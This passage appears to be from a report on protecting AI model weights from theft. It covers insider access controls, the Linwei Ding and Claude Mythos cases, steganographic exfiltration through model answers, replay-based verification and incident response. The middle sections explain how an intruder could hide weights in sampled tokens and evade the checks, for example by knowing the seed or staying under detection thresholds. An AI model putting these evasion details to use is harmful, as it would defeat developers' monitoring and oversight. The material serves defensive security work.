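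RAND also points out that most work with a model doesn't need unrestricted access to the whole weight file. Researchers could instead send requests through an interface that runs the model without exposing its weights. People would then rarely read the file directly, and each time they did would be worth asking about. RAND also recommends confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights while a machine is working with them. This would make it harder to copy weights from memory, a kind of theft that leaves no file read in the log. RAND found strong agreement in the industry on confidential computing but ranks it as the hardest of its urgent measures.

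Thiergart argued that separating information as strictly as US government insider programmes typically do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. If she is right, many people will keep some access, so developers will have to rely more on monitoring and will have more ordinary activity to sort through.

Developers have published more about how they restrict access to model weights than about how they monitor it. Anthropic has named two-person authorisation and caps on outgoing data among its controls, but outsiders can't judge its monitoring because they don't know how often its alarms fire or how many simulated thefts they would catch. This secrecy is reasonable, since an insider who knew a monitoring limit could keep their reads below it.

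People have also disputed which potential thieves Anthropic's promises cover. Its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard, which sets the protection required for its more dangerous models, excludes "sophisticated insiders" from its scope. In an online exchange, a critic argued that this category includes people at partner companies who have authorised access to the weights and whose interests differ from Anthropic's. The critic first estimated that hundreds of people had both opportunity and motive, then allowed that it might be only tens.

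Someone at Anthropic replied that the standard does cover partners' employees with physical access to the machines but no authorised access to weights. They had the impression that the company was highly protected against this group, though they had not followed every detail of how it vetted its partners. They also said that a theft by someone out of scope would still count as a security incident. The critic doubted that the company was so well protected, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

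Part of the disagreement seems to come from the word "authorised". The critic came to recognise that permission to use weights is different from permission to move them to a new machine or to work on them without detailed logging. A developer that grants these permissions separately can treat an unapproved copy as a breach even when the person was allowed to run the model. Even if a standard leaves authorised staff out of scope, the log should record their reads, because a behavioural alarm is least likely to flag them.

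### Linwei Ding at Google

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives one of the fuller public descriptions of how an AI developer watches its own staff. According to the indictment, Google's data loss prevention system monitored certain transfers into and out of its network. Google logged employees' uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It also compared badge swipes at doors with the internet addresses of logins, and a mismatch sent the security team an "Impossible Location Signal". Google automatically limited network access for staff travelling to China.

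Linwei Ding, the engineer in that case, had legitimate access to the documents he took. The indictment alleges that he copied their contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account. *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, a US Department of Justice press release, described this as a way around the data loss prevention system. Neither document explains why it worked, but presumably the new PDFs no longer carried the names or markings that the system checked for.

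| Date | What happened | Days since the first upload |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading | 0 |
| 2 May 2023 | Last upload to the first personal account | 346 |
| 2 December 2023 | Ding, in China, uploads to a second personal account | 560 |
| 8 December 2023 | A Google investigator interviews him | 566 |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of his start-up and finds the earlier uploads | 587 |
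| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home | 595 |

The main theft went unnoticed for 19 months, including nearly eight months after the last upload. The file count also grew, from more than 500 in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) to more than 1,000 in the 2025 version. The Wire China's report on the trial gives the prosecutors' figures as more than 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, including 2,425 pages they called trade secrets.

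In December 2023, an alarm alerted Google's security staff to 66 files going to Ding's personal account. Because some held information about employees, the staff suspected that he might be leaving and planning to recruit colleagues. The investigator, Bradley Fuller, called Ding by video at 9 a.m. in California, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that he didn't think Ding was in the office. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any Google material, and Fuller then closed the case.

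Google's detection worked, but its triage failed. The company already had the records of the earlier uploads but did not search Ding's history until three weeks later, after a tip that he had presented his own company at an investor conference in Beijing. The delay mattered because Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer after the interview, based on the U.S. Department of Justice's statement that he did so less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but Google detected only the December uploads without the tip.

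A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on 4, 6 and 8 December while Ding was in China. Based on the indictment's description of the location signal, a login from a Chinese address on those days should have set it off, but no such alert appears in the indictment's account of the investigation. Ding may have hidden his address or not logged in, or the alert may have been lost among others. Google discovered the scans on 29 December by watching footage from the entrance.

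Searching a person's whole history when an alarm concerns them, instead of only the files that set it off, would have shortened this case. It also helps to keep logs long enough, as Google did. Neither practice needs new technology. Ding uploaded nearly 600 documents in the first three months, according to The Wire China. If Google had deleted its logs after a year, the entries for those uploads would have been gone by the time anyone looked.

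A thief copying terabytes of weights would have more trouble hiding the traffic than Ding did with documents. But the thief could also finish in a day, so three weeks between the first alarm and a proper search would be far too long.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that the evidence could not show that Ding "knew or intended" at the time to benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day and nearly $190,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the usual range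 as zero to six months. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that by October Ding was appealing and the State Department had sanctioned his business network.

The logs gave prosecutors good evidence of what Ding copied and when, but much weaker evidence of his purpose. His lawyers said the files were personal notes, and The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone.

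### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

The small online group that got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could send the model questions and read the answers, but nobody reported that it had taken the weights. It got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. Its members apparently guessed the web address from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier ones, according to The Next Web. Fortune (2026) adds that they knew about Anthropic's past practices from material that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The evidence for the intrusion is fairly good, because Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The claim that the group never used the model for hacking is weaker, because Bloomberg attributed it to an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

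Fortune wrote that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, describes such environments as secure, with strong access controls, so the weakness was in a part of the system that was supposed to be safe.

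A perfect log of weight reads would probably not have revealed any of this. The inference servers had already loaded the model for legitimate customers, so answering a few more questions required no new copy, key release or unusual amount of outgoing data. The useful evidence would have been records of which account sent each request, from what address, and whether that person was on the list of approved users. Some of those records may belong to the vendor, so a developer that lets a contractor host access to a restricted model should make sure it receives them as they are written.

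## Detecting weights hidden in ordinary model output

A developer can cut almost every connection between an inference server and the outside world, but the server still has to send answers to customers. An intruder who controls the server can encode pieces of the weights in the word choice of answers that read normally. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding data in innocent-looking material. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account can then collect the answers and decode them. Logs of file reads and outgoing traffic may contain nothing unusual.

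Rinberg and colleagues describe two simple filters. One looks for odd patterns such as long strings of numbers, and the other uses a second language model to measure how surprising the text is. Both can catch a thief who sends raw data but can miss one who sticks to plausible words. The researchers' own check relies on the developer being able to run the same model again and find out what the answer should have been, an advantage that defenders rarely have.

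### Replaying an answer

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the server picks one partly at random. The randomness comes from a seed, a starting number that software expands into a fixed series of random-looking numbers. Anyone who has the model, the prompt, the settings and the seed can therefore repeat the choices. The check works as follows:

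1. A gateway between the inference server and its customers records each prompt and answer, along with the seed and the exact versions of the model and code.
2. A separate, trusted machine picks some of these records at random.
3. It feeds the prompt and the recorded answer through its own copy of the model, and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. It compares its predictions with the tokens the server sent.

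The trusted machine reads the recorded answer instead of writing its own because one different word changes the text that follows. For example, "the cat sat on" and "the cat sat beside" have different continuations, so two separately written answers would soon have little in common. Reading is also typically 3 to 10 times faster than writing, because a model can process existing text in parallel.

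Many servers pick tokens with a method called Gumbel-max sampling. The software uses the seed to give each token a random offset, adds the offset to the token's score, and sends the token with the highest total:

`total = score + temperature × offset`

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the answers are. Here is an invented example for "The cat sat on the", with a temperature of 1:

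| Token | Model's score | Offset from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 5.10 | 0.30 | 5.40 |
| sofa | 4.60 | 0.79 | 5.39 |
| floor | 3.90 | 0.20 | 4.10 |

The trusted machine predicts "mat". If the server sent "sofa", the gap is only 0.01, and a tiny calculation error could have reversed the order. If it sent "floor", the gap is 1.30, which is much harder to explain as an error. Without the seed, a checker could only establish that all three words are reasonable.

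### Why honest servers also mismatch

GPUs, the processors that run large models, round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a calculator rounds every result to a whole number, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. On an inference server, the order depends on the type of GPU, the software, and how many requests the server is processing together, which changes from moment to moment. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off and produced 80 different answers.

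Their method, Token-DiFR, scores each token by the gap between its total and the highest total. To measure the noise, they had honest servers generate several hundred thousand tokens in each of several setups, then replayed the answers on one reference setup. The table shows part of the results, with a deliberately wrong seed in the last row for comparison:

| Model and how it produced the answers | Tokens that match | Gap that 1 token in 100 exceeds | Gap that 1 in 1,000 exceeds |
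|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, same setup | 99% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, different GPU type | 99% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same setup | nearly 100% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different GPU type | 97% | 0.61 | 4.02 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different software | 95% | 2.26 | 5.24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrong seed | 85% | 4.27 | 6.70 |

The gaps exclude a few tokens, at most 0.24% in any row, that the reference setup would have ruled out. The paper's figure of over 98% matching tokens is too high for Qwen3-30B-A3B on a different GPU type or with different software. Even with the wrong seed, 85% match, because the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one token. Most tokens therefore provide little evidence of whether anyone tampered with the server, and the check depends on the minority of positions where more than one token was reasonably likely.

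A developer can reduce the noise by replaying answers with the same software on the same type of GPU. On fixed hardware, software that always adds numbers in the same order removes much of the remaining noise, but large services often mix several types of GPU. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. They expect replay to work there too if the server records how it chose each token.

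The same check also finds ordinary bugs, which gives developers another reason to run it. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks.

### How much a thief can still send

Rinberg and colleagues use the size of the gap to estimate how likely an honest server would be to send each token, and flag tokens below a threshold. They then count how many tokens the check would accept at each position. If it accepts only one, the thief can send nothing there. If it accepts two, the thief can send one bit, and n acceptable tokens allow at most log2(n) bits. This limit holds for any code the thief might invent, so the researchers don't have to guess the code.

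About 0.1% of honestly generated tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B got the worst possible score, so the researchers also looked at how highly the model had ranked each token before the random offsets were added. A token with a bad score is "suspicious" if it ranks near the top and "dangerous" if it doesn't. With a cutoff at the top eight, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits, compared with about 16 for a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

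They tested four open models, the largest with 30 billion weights, on 500 prompts with answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information a thief could send through the channel to less than 0.5% of what it could otherwise carry, which accounts for the 200-fold slowdown. The results were slightly worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

The paper is inconsistent about the false-positive rate (the share of honest tokens that the check flags), which is below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. A terabyte of text is roughly 250 billion tokens. A service that sent and replayed that much in a day would flag up to 2.5 billion honest tokens at the higher rate and 25 million at the lower one, both too many to review by hand.

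The 200-fold figure compares the check with no restriction at all, when a thief could send gibberish carrying 16 bits per token. Natural-looking text carries much less. Karvonen and colleagues' measurements imply that Qwen3-30B-A3B has only about 0.4 bits of real choice per token, on average, and the check leaves 0.08 bits (0.5% of 16). By this rough calculation, the check slows a thief who has to write natural text about fivefold. The theft would take 200 days with the check and about 40 days without it, compared with one day if the thief could send gibberish.

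A thief who adapts to the check may also steal weights faster than the tests indicate. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that such an attacker can cut the slowdown to about 100-fold. A 1 TB model would then take 100 days to steal, or 10 days if the thief can compress it to a tenth of its size.

### What the check has to trust

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the intruder controls the inference server completely, so several other things have to be out of the intruder's reach:

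- **The log.** An intruder who controls the log could record the honest answer and send a different one. The gateway therefore has to record what leaves, and block any answer that has no matching request. The researchers suggest storing the records in a Merkle tree and signing the hashes with a key that only the logging device holds.
- **The trusted machine.** The same intruder may try to capture it. A developer can run older code on it from before the break-in, or have separate teams run several such machines. Each one holds another copy of the weights, but it needs to send out little more than a pass or fail, so a very low egress cap is practical.
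- **The random selection.** A thief who can predict which answers the machine will replay can hide data in the others.
- **The seed.** An intruder who can choose the seed can send data through that choice, and every token will still match. The paper's main text allows customers to set the seed, but its appendix rules this out. A developer should follow the appendix.
- **Other ways out.** The check doesn't cover stolen disks, or signals hidden in the timing of answers.

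The check also can't detect weights that the model itself reveals as part of its normal behaviour, because the replay would produce the same answer.

The trusted machine can replay a random sample of answers rather than all of them. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of about 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The larger sample may be necessary because a single altered answer can look much like an unaltered one.

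### Adding up evidence over many answers

Rinberg and colleagues left developers to decide how to combine the results for individual tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a running test that accumulates weak evidence across answers. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the two 2025 papers on replay checking.

Across the four models in this study, 41–87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so counting such answers would be nearly useless. The test instead considers how far the top token led the runner-up at the position of the mismatch. In the cat example, "mat" led by only 0.01, so a mismatch there is weak evidence. If "mat" had led by 1.2, sending any other word would be suspicious. Honest servers mismatched on roughly 10–40% of tokens where the lead was smallest, but on fewer than 0.1% where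 it was widest.

For each answer, let A be 1 if it contains a mismatch where the lead was at or above a set threshold, and 0 if it doesn't. Let q be a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers get a 1. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the test multiplies it by:

`1 + λ(A − q)`

The number λ controls how strongly the test reacts. The test sets it using earlier answers only, and never above 0.5 ÷ q. If q is 0.05, the highest possible λ is 10:

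```
flagged answer:  1 + 10 × (1 − 0.05) = 10.5
clean answer:    1 + 10 × (0 − 0.05) = 0.5
```

If an honest server has 5% of its answers flagged, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence is not expected to grow. It grows quickly if a server keeps producing flagged answers. With λ held at 10, the sequence flagged, clean, flagged, flagged takes the evidence to 10.5, 5.25, 55 and 579.

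The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 200. Ville's inequality guarantees that evidence with an average multiplier of at most 1 has no more than a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the test runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that they set q too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. Unlike an ordinary statistical test, this one doesn't become less reliable if someone checks it after every answer and stops when the result looks bad.

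The full test runs seven of these calculations, each with a different threshold, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. A defender therefore doesn't have to guess whether a thief will cause many mismatches where the lead is narrow or a few where it is wide. When the share of answers flagged is q or less, λ falls to zero and the evidence does not change.

### Which thieves the running test catches

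The results depend heavily on whether the thief knows the seed. Without it, the thief can't tell which positions are close calls, so some mismatches fall where the lead is wide. For every model, the test raised an alarm in all 1,000 simulated streams of such answers and in none of the honest streams. The median alarm came after 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model.

A thief who knows the seed can restrict changes to close calls, where honest servers also mismatch. The table shows how often the test caught this thief within 250 answers, at three rates of leakage:

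| Model | 0.007–0.010 bits per token | 0.017–0.026 bits per token | 0.030–0.047 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. They had three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two models, including some where the lead was wide, which made the thief's mismatches harder to distinguish from honest ones. The cause may be that small rounding differences change which parts the model uses, but four models are too few to establish this.

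The undetected leaks are slow. At 0.03 bits per token, a service that sends 250 billion tokens a day would leak just under 1 GB of weights a day. Stealing 1 TB would take nearly three years, or three and a half months if the thief compressed the weights to a tenth of their size. Testing more than 250 answers, which a large service produces almost immediately, might also catch some of these leaks.

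Small secrets are much harder to protect. At the same rate, a 256-bit decryption key would leak in about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of the average length in the Qwen3-30B-A3B test. A thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only that key to decrypt it. Developers should encrypt backups with keys that no inference server ever holds.

Keeping the seed from the thief makes a large difference, so moving the random choice to a separate component is worthwhile. The inference server could send its scores to an isolated machine that picks the token, or commit to its scores before it learns the random numbers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the seed would stay secret if an intruder captured the whole server. The attacks they tested also need the accomplice to see the model's probabilities for several candidate tokens. Anthropic's public interface doesn't provide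 these probabilities, which would block these attacks but not a slower code that the accomplice could read from the text alone.

### False alarms and live services

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried the earlier classification on the same streams, with an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. The alarm went off on 98–100% of honest streams and on none of the streams from a thief without the seed. The thief chose tokens the model ranked highly, which count as "suspicious" at worst. Honest sampling sometimes picks a low-ranked token, and a mismatch there counts as "dangerous".

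The comparison is a little unfair to Rinberg and colleagues, who never proposed raising an alarm over a single flagged token. Any such rule would perform poorly, because the honest test sets contained 52,000 to 112,000 tokens each, and even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce 5 to 11 false flags per stream.

The running test has not had a realistic trial either. The largest model had 32 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has. For each model and setting, the researchers made their 1,000 streams by drawing repeatedly from the same 250 answers, so the streams are not independent experiments. The servers handled one request at a time, which avoided the noise that changing load causes on a busy service.

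The 1% bound also holds only while conditions stay the same. A new model version, GPU type or software update requires fresh calibration, and a change in what customers ask may require it too. Calibration has to use answers from a server known to be uncompromised, because otherwise the thief's mismatches become part of the test's baseline. A developer that updates its software every week would need a new set of trustworthy answers every week.

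In the simulated thefts, the thief used every answer, which makes detection easier. Suppose instead that the thief alters only 1% of answers and the test flags all of those. With q at 0.05, the share of flagged answers rises from 5% to about 6%, and one of the seven calculations would need roughly 6,000 replayed answers to reach 200. A large service could replay that many, and the thief would smuggle out the weights a hundred times more slowly, but the alarm would no longer come within a dozen answers.

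The developer also has to decide which answers to group together. One test for the whole service could miss a single captured server, since its answers would be a tiny part of the total. A separate test for each server avoids that, but each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, so with 10,000 servers the developer should expect up to 100 before the next calibration. That is still fewer than the 200 a day in the earlier example of file-access alarms.

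## The response plan, from first alarm to recovery

When an alarm goes off, the analyst on duty, who may be alone at night, has to work out whether the theft is real and what to switch off. A response plan settles as much of this as possible in advance. It defines what counts as an incident, names the people who act and lists what they can switch off. If a 1 TB model is leaving at 1,000 GB a day, another 42 GB or so, about 4% of the weights, leaves during an hour spent looking for a phone number.

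### The general framework and what AI guidance adds

The standard US reference is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are everyday preparation, which means setting policy and authority, knowing what the organisation owns and what threatens it, and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. The 2012 edition described a cycle of phases. Incidents were fairly rare then, and teams usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues want teams to share lessons as soon as they learn them.

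The revision leaves out detailed technical instructions because they change too often for a single document. A developer can use it to check its plan for missing parts, but it doesn't explain how to do tasks such as copying the memory of a compromised server.

Guidance written for AI systems fills some of the gaps. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, mainly to help companies and government share information about incidents. Raunak and Cihon (2026) quote the playbook's definition of an incident in *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides. The definition includes anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality of an AI system, so a response plan can start before any weights have been taken. The slides list model theft as an attack on AI, and list using distillation to train an uncensored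 model separately, as misuse.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is more practical. It has a table of who does what, a standard layout for playbooks (step-by-step instructions for one type of incident) and advice on evidence. It lists model exfiltration as a suitable subject for a playbook. Its six worked samples deal with attacks such as poisoned data and malicious instructions to a model, but none is about stolen weights. The closest sample covers the abuse of cloud credentials, which a thief might use to reach the weights.

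In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Working out why a complicated system failed can take weeks, and staff need to know what to do with it in the meantime. Japan's AI Safety Institute has a scheme for extending ordinary incident response to AI, but its summary is about malfunctions. Centralising weights, as RAND advises, makes a response easier because it leaves fewer places to check. However, RAND's study excluded planning for harm after a theft.

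Official US guidance on this subject is still developing. NIST (2026) received more than 1,400 comments on a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, a guide to applying its general security framework to AI. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon announced plans to update incident response practice for attacks on AI, and their colleague Nelson (2026) presented possible changes in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*.

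Developers' frameworks used to contain little about incident response. A December 2024 article in Tech Policy Press criticised Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for having no clear, detailed plans for incidents involving released models. Anthropic had committed to "develop internal safety procedures for incident scenarios" but gave no details. The criticism is nearly two years old and concerns misuse rather than theft, so it is weak evidence of how well these companies would handle a theft now. Developers could keep their alarm limits and the details of their switches private and still publish their target times, the roles in their response team and what they would do after a leak.

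### What the plan contains

| Part of the plan | What to write down | A common way to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and triggers | Which models, sites and partners it covers, and which signals start it | Waiting for proof of theft |
| Roles and deputies | An incident commander, technical lead, record keeper, lawyer and spokesperson, each with a deputy | Depending on someone who is on a plane |
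| Contact list | Private numbers for staff, the cloud provider, the data centre and outside investigators | Keeping the only copy on the company network |
| Map of the weights | Every copy, with its owner, format, keys and possible routes out | Forgetting backups, laptops and partners' copies |
| Containment actions | Each switch, who may use it, how long it takes and what else it breaks | Listing a switch that nobody has tried |
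| Evidence rules | What to save first, where to store it and who signs for it | Wiping a machine to get it running again |
| Message templates | Drafts for staff, customers, partners and authorities | Writing the first draft during the incident |
| Next test | A date and the name of the person responsible | Leaving the date open |

Deputies matter because several people have to be available at once. Suppose four people are essential and each has a 90% chance of answering the phone at night. The chance that all four answer is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If each has an equally reachable deputy, each role has a 99% chance of being filled, and the chance of filling all four rises to 96%.

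Nelson and colleagues recommend an inventory of data that lists its owners and its logical and physical locations, and give this medium priority for a typical organisation. It should be among an AI developer's highest priorities, because an analyst who doesn't know where the copies of the model are can't tell which ones an intruder could have reached. The inventory should also show how data normally moves between machines, so that an unusual route stands out. It would be very useful to a thief, so the developer should keep it offline and show it to few people.

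In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI, the incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, an AI engineer carries it out, lawyers advise, and communications staff are told. The plan must also state who may approve each action when the commander can't be reached.

The plan should also give outside companies roles. If a cloud provider runs the machines, the contract should specify whether the provider may disconnect them without asking and whom it must call. Nelson and colleagues point out that the provider may have a malicious insider or an intruder. The plan therefore needs a way to cut off the provider's access.

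They also recommend preparing a procedure for rebuilding the company's main login system in an emergency, because an intruder who controls that system can restore every account the defenders disable. Another item that is easy to neglect is a monitored address where outsiders can report a suspected breach. Outside tips revealed both the contractors' access to Mythos Preview and Linwei Ding's earlier uploads, so a report left unread over a weekend could do more harm than a missed alarm.

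### Five questions for triage

The analyst should ask these questions in order, because the first two decide whether to start containment:

| Question | Where to look | What the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone read the weights without a good reason? | Storage log, key releases, approvals | Whether this could be weight theft at all |
| Did data leave? | Counters on the outgoing cables | Whether the loss has begun |
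| How much? | Bytes read and bytes sent, side by side | How near the thief is to a usable copy |
| Can the thief decrypt it? | Key server log | Whether the files are of any use |
| Is the thief still inside? | Other machines and accounts | Whether containment has worked |

If the intruder has taken control of an inference server, the analyst should assume that the intruder could read the weights, even if the storage log contains no suspicious activity, because the server already has them in memory.

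Thieves often gather files on one internal machine before sending them out, so a team that finds the weights at that stage can still prevent the entire loss.

To estimate how much of a model was stolen, responders need to know both how much data the account read and how much left, because the thief may have compressed the data before sending it out. If the account read 100 GB of a 1 TB model and 100 GB left, the thief probably has a tenth of the model. If the same 100 GB left but the account read the entire terabyte, the thief may have compressed the model to a tenth of its size and taken all of it.

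If the thief took encrypted files and the key server didn't release the key to their machine, the developer has lost much less, as long as the key stays secret. But thieves also encrypt the data they send out, so the analyst can't see what it contains. Until evidence shows otherwise, it's safest to assume that unexplained outgoing data contains model weights.

The last question is the hardest, and finding one clean machine does little to answer it. Nelson and colleagues advise searching other likely targets as well as the machines known to be involved, because a superficial search can let an incident continue unnoticed elsewhere.

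If each question takes 12 minutes, answering all five before acting would mean losing about 42 GB at the earlier rate, compared with 17 GB if the analyst acts after two. The analyst should therefore call for containment once unexplained reads and unexplained outgoing traffic coincide, and answer the remaining questions afterwards.

Teams also need to rank an incident against others. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how critical the asset is, the effects on operations and data, how far the attack has progressed, who the attacker is, and whether recovery is possible. A scheme that mostly measures disruption would rank weight theft too low, because the model keeps working while someone copies it. Unauthorised copying of a frontier model should start at the highest severity, which can be lowered later.

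### Containment actions, from cheap to costly

The times below are rough estimates for a company that has already tested its switches. The actions run roughly from the least to the most disruptive:

| Action | Time to take effect | What it stops | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke one account and end its sessions | 1–5 minutes | Use of that login | One person can't work, and the intruder may notice |
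| Lower the egress cap | 1–5 minutes | Nothing, but it slows every theft over the network | Slower answers and file transfers |
| Withhold decryption keys | About 5 minutes | New machines opening the weights | Servers that restart can't reload the model |
| Isolate one machine | 5–15 minutes | Copying through that machine | Its jobs stop |
| Cut a research cluster's outgoing traffic | 5–30 minutes | All theft over that cluster's network connection | Jobs that need outside data fail, and remote staff lose access |
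| Stop the model's public service | 10–60 minutes | Theft hidden in answers | Every customer loses the model |
| Disconnect a whole data centre | 30 minutes or more | All network theft from the site | Every service there stops, and engineers may have to travel to restore it |

The right response depends on how the thief is taking the weights. Revoking an employee's account doesn't stop someone who controls an inference server and hides weights in its answers. Cutting off a research cluster's traffic doesn't stop that person either if the inference servers have their own connection. Neither action stops someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the plan also needs to include the door guards' phone number.

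Guidance on AI incidents often lists a different set of actions. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests measures such as emergency prompt filters, rate limits and blocking users. Tech Policy Press lists similar steps, from blocking individual users to shutting down the model. Most of these control how people use a model on the developer's servers. A rate limit might slow the leakage of weights through the model's answers, but a prompt filter has no effect on someone copying the weight files.

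Starting with the least disruptive action can warn an intruder who has other ways in, and they may then copy faster or start destroying logs. When data is already leaving, it is better to block outbound traffic first and then disable all the suspect accounts together. When the evidence is weaker, lowering the egress cap is a good first step because it gains time and is easy to reverse.

Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment actions while also letting staff choose actions by hand. The egress cap is a good candidate for automation. Automatically cutting a cluster's traffic is more reasonable for an alarm that needs three signals to agree, which in the earlier example would fire about eight times a year, than for one that fires 200 times a day.

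Each action should also have a time limit. Nelson and colleagues distinguish emergency measures that last hours, temporary measures that last perhaps two weeks, and permanent fixes. A research cluster can probably manage without outside connections overnight, but not for two weeks. The plan should therefore specify what will replace the full disconnection, such as a short list of addresses that machines may contact.

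Defenders sometimes want to watch an intruder before acting, to learn who the intruder is and what else they control. In-Q-Tel recommends that a containment plan give guidance on whether to wait. Nelson and colleagues write that some organisations redirect the intruder to a sandbox, an isolated copy of a system where the intruder can do little harm. They advise consulting the legal department first, because the intruder may break into other systems during the delay.

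Watching a thief makes sense while they are still looking for the weights, but once copying starts, more of the weights may be lost the longer the developer watches. The developer could limit the loss by slowing outbound transfers almost to a stop, or by replacing the files being copied with files of random numbers of the same size. The second option takes preparation, and a thief who tests an early piece of the file may discover the switch.

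### Saving the evidence

If weights are still leaving the network, the response team can usually disconnect the machine first and make forensic copies afterwards, because cutting the connection leaves the machine's memory intact. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making the copies before containment, which is reasonable if the attack has already finished. During an ongoing theft at 1,000 GB a day, a 20-minute delay lets another 14 GB out. The intruder's program might erase itself when it loses its connection, but that risk is probably worth taking.

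The team should leave the machine on, because its memory holds running programs, open connections and sometimes the intruder's passwords or encryption keys, all of which are lost when the power goes off. Copying 1 TB of memory at 1 GB a second takes about 17 minutes, so the plan should list which machines to copy first. A copy from an inference server may also contain the model's weights, so investigators must protect it as carefully as the model itself.

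The coalition also lists copies of the model weights as evidence to preserve. If investigators suspect only theft, a hash of each file is enough to show which version the thief read. A full copy is useful when the intruder may have altered the weights, because they can compare it with a clean version.

Next, the team needs to work out which log entries it can trust. It should get the last root the witness countersigned and record it with the time. Investigators then recompute the log, check every tag and request a consistency proof between that root and the current one. They should work on a copy so that a mistake doesn't damage the original. Even if the checks succeed, a captured machine's log is reliable only up to the takeover.

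Cutting outgoing traffic stops new roots and log entries from reaching any witnesses and remote log servers on the other side of the connection, which may set off further alarms. The developer can leave open one path that carries only roots, at a few dozen bytes a minute. Otherwise, someone has to carry the latest root out by hand.

Each item of evidence needs a record of who has handled it, known as a chain of custody. An entry might read:

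`item 7 | memory of research-12 | copied 01:05 by duty analyst | SHA-256 9c41… | sealed drive 3 | received 01:40 by lawyer`

If the hash still matches in court a year later, the drive's contents have not changed since someone computed the hash. Nelson and colleagues note that teams don't follow formal custody rules in every incident, since most malware infections never lead to a prosecution. A theft of weights might well lead to one, so a developer should follow the rules from the start. The team should also record its own actions from the start, and Nelson and colleagues say a paper logbook is enough. Without that record, investigators may later mistake a defender's login for the intruder's.

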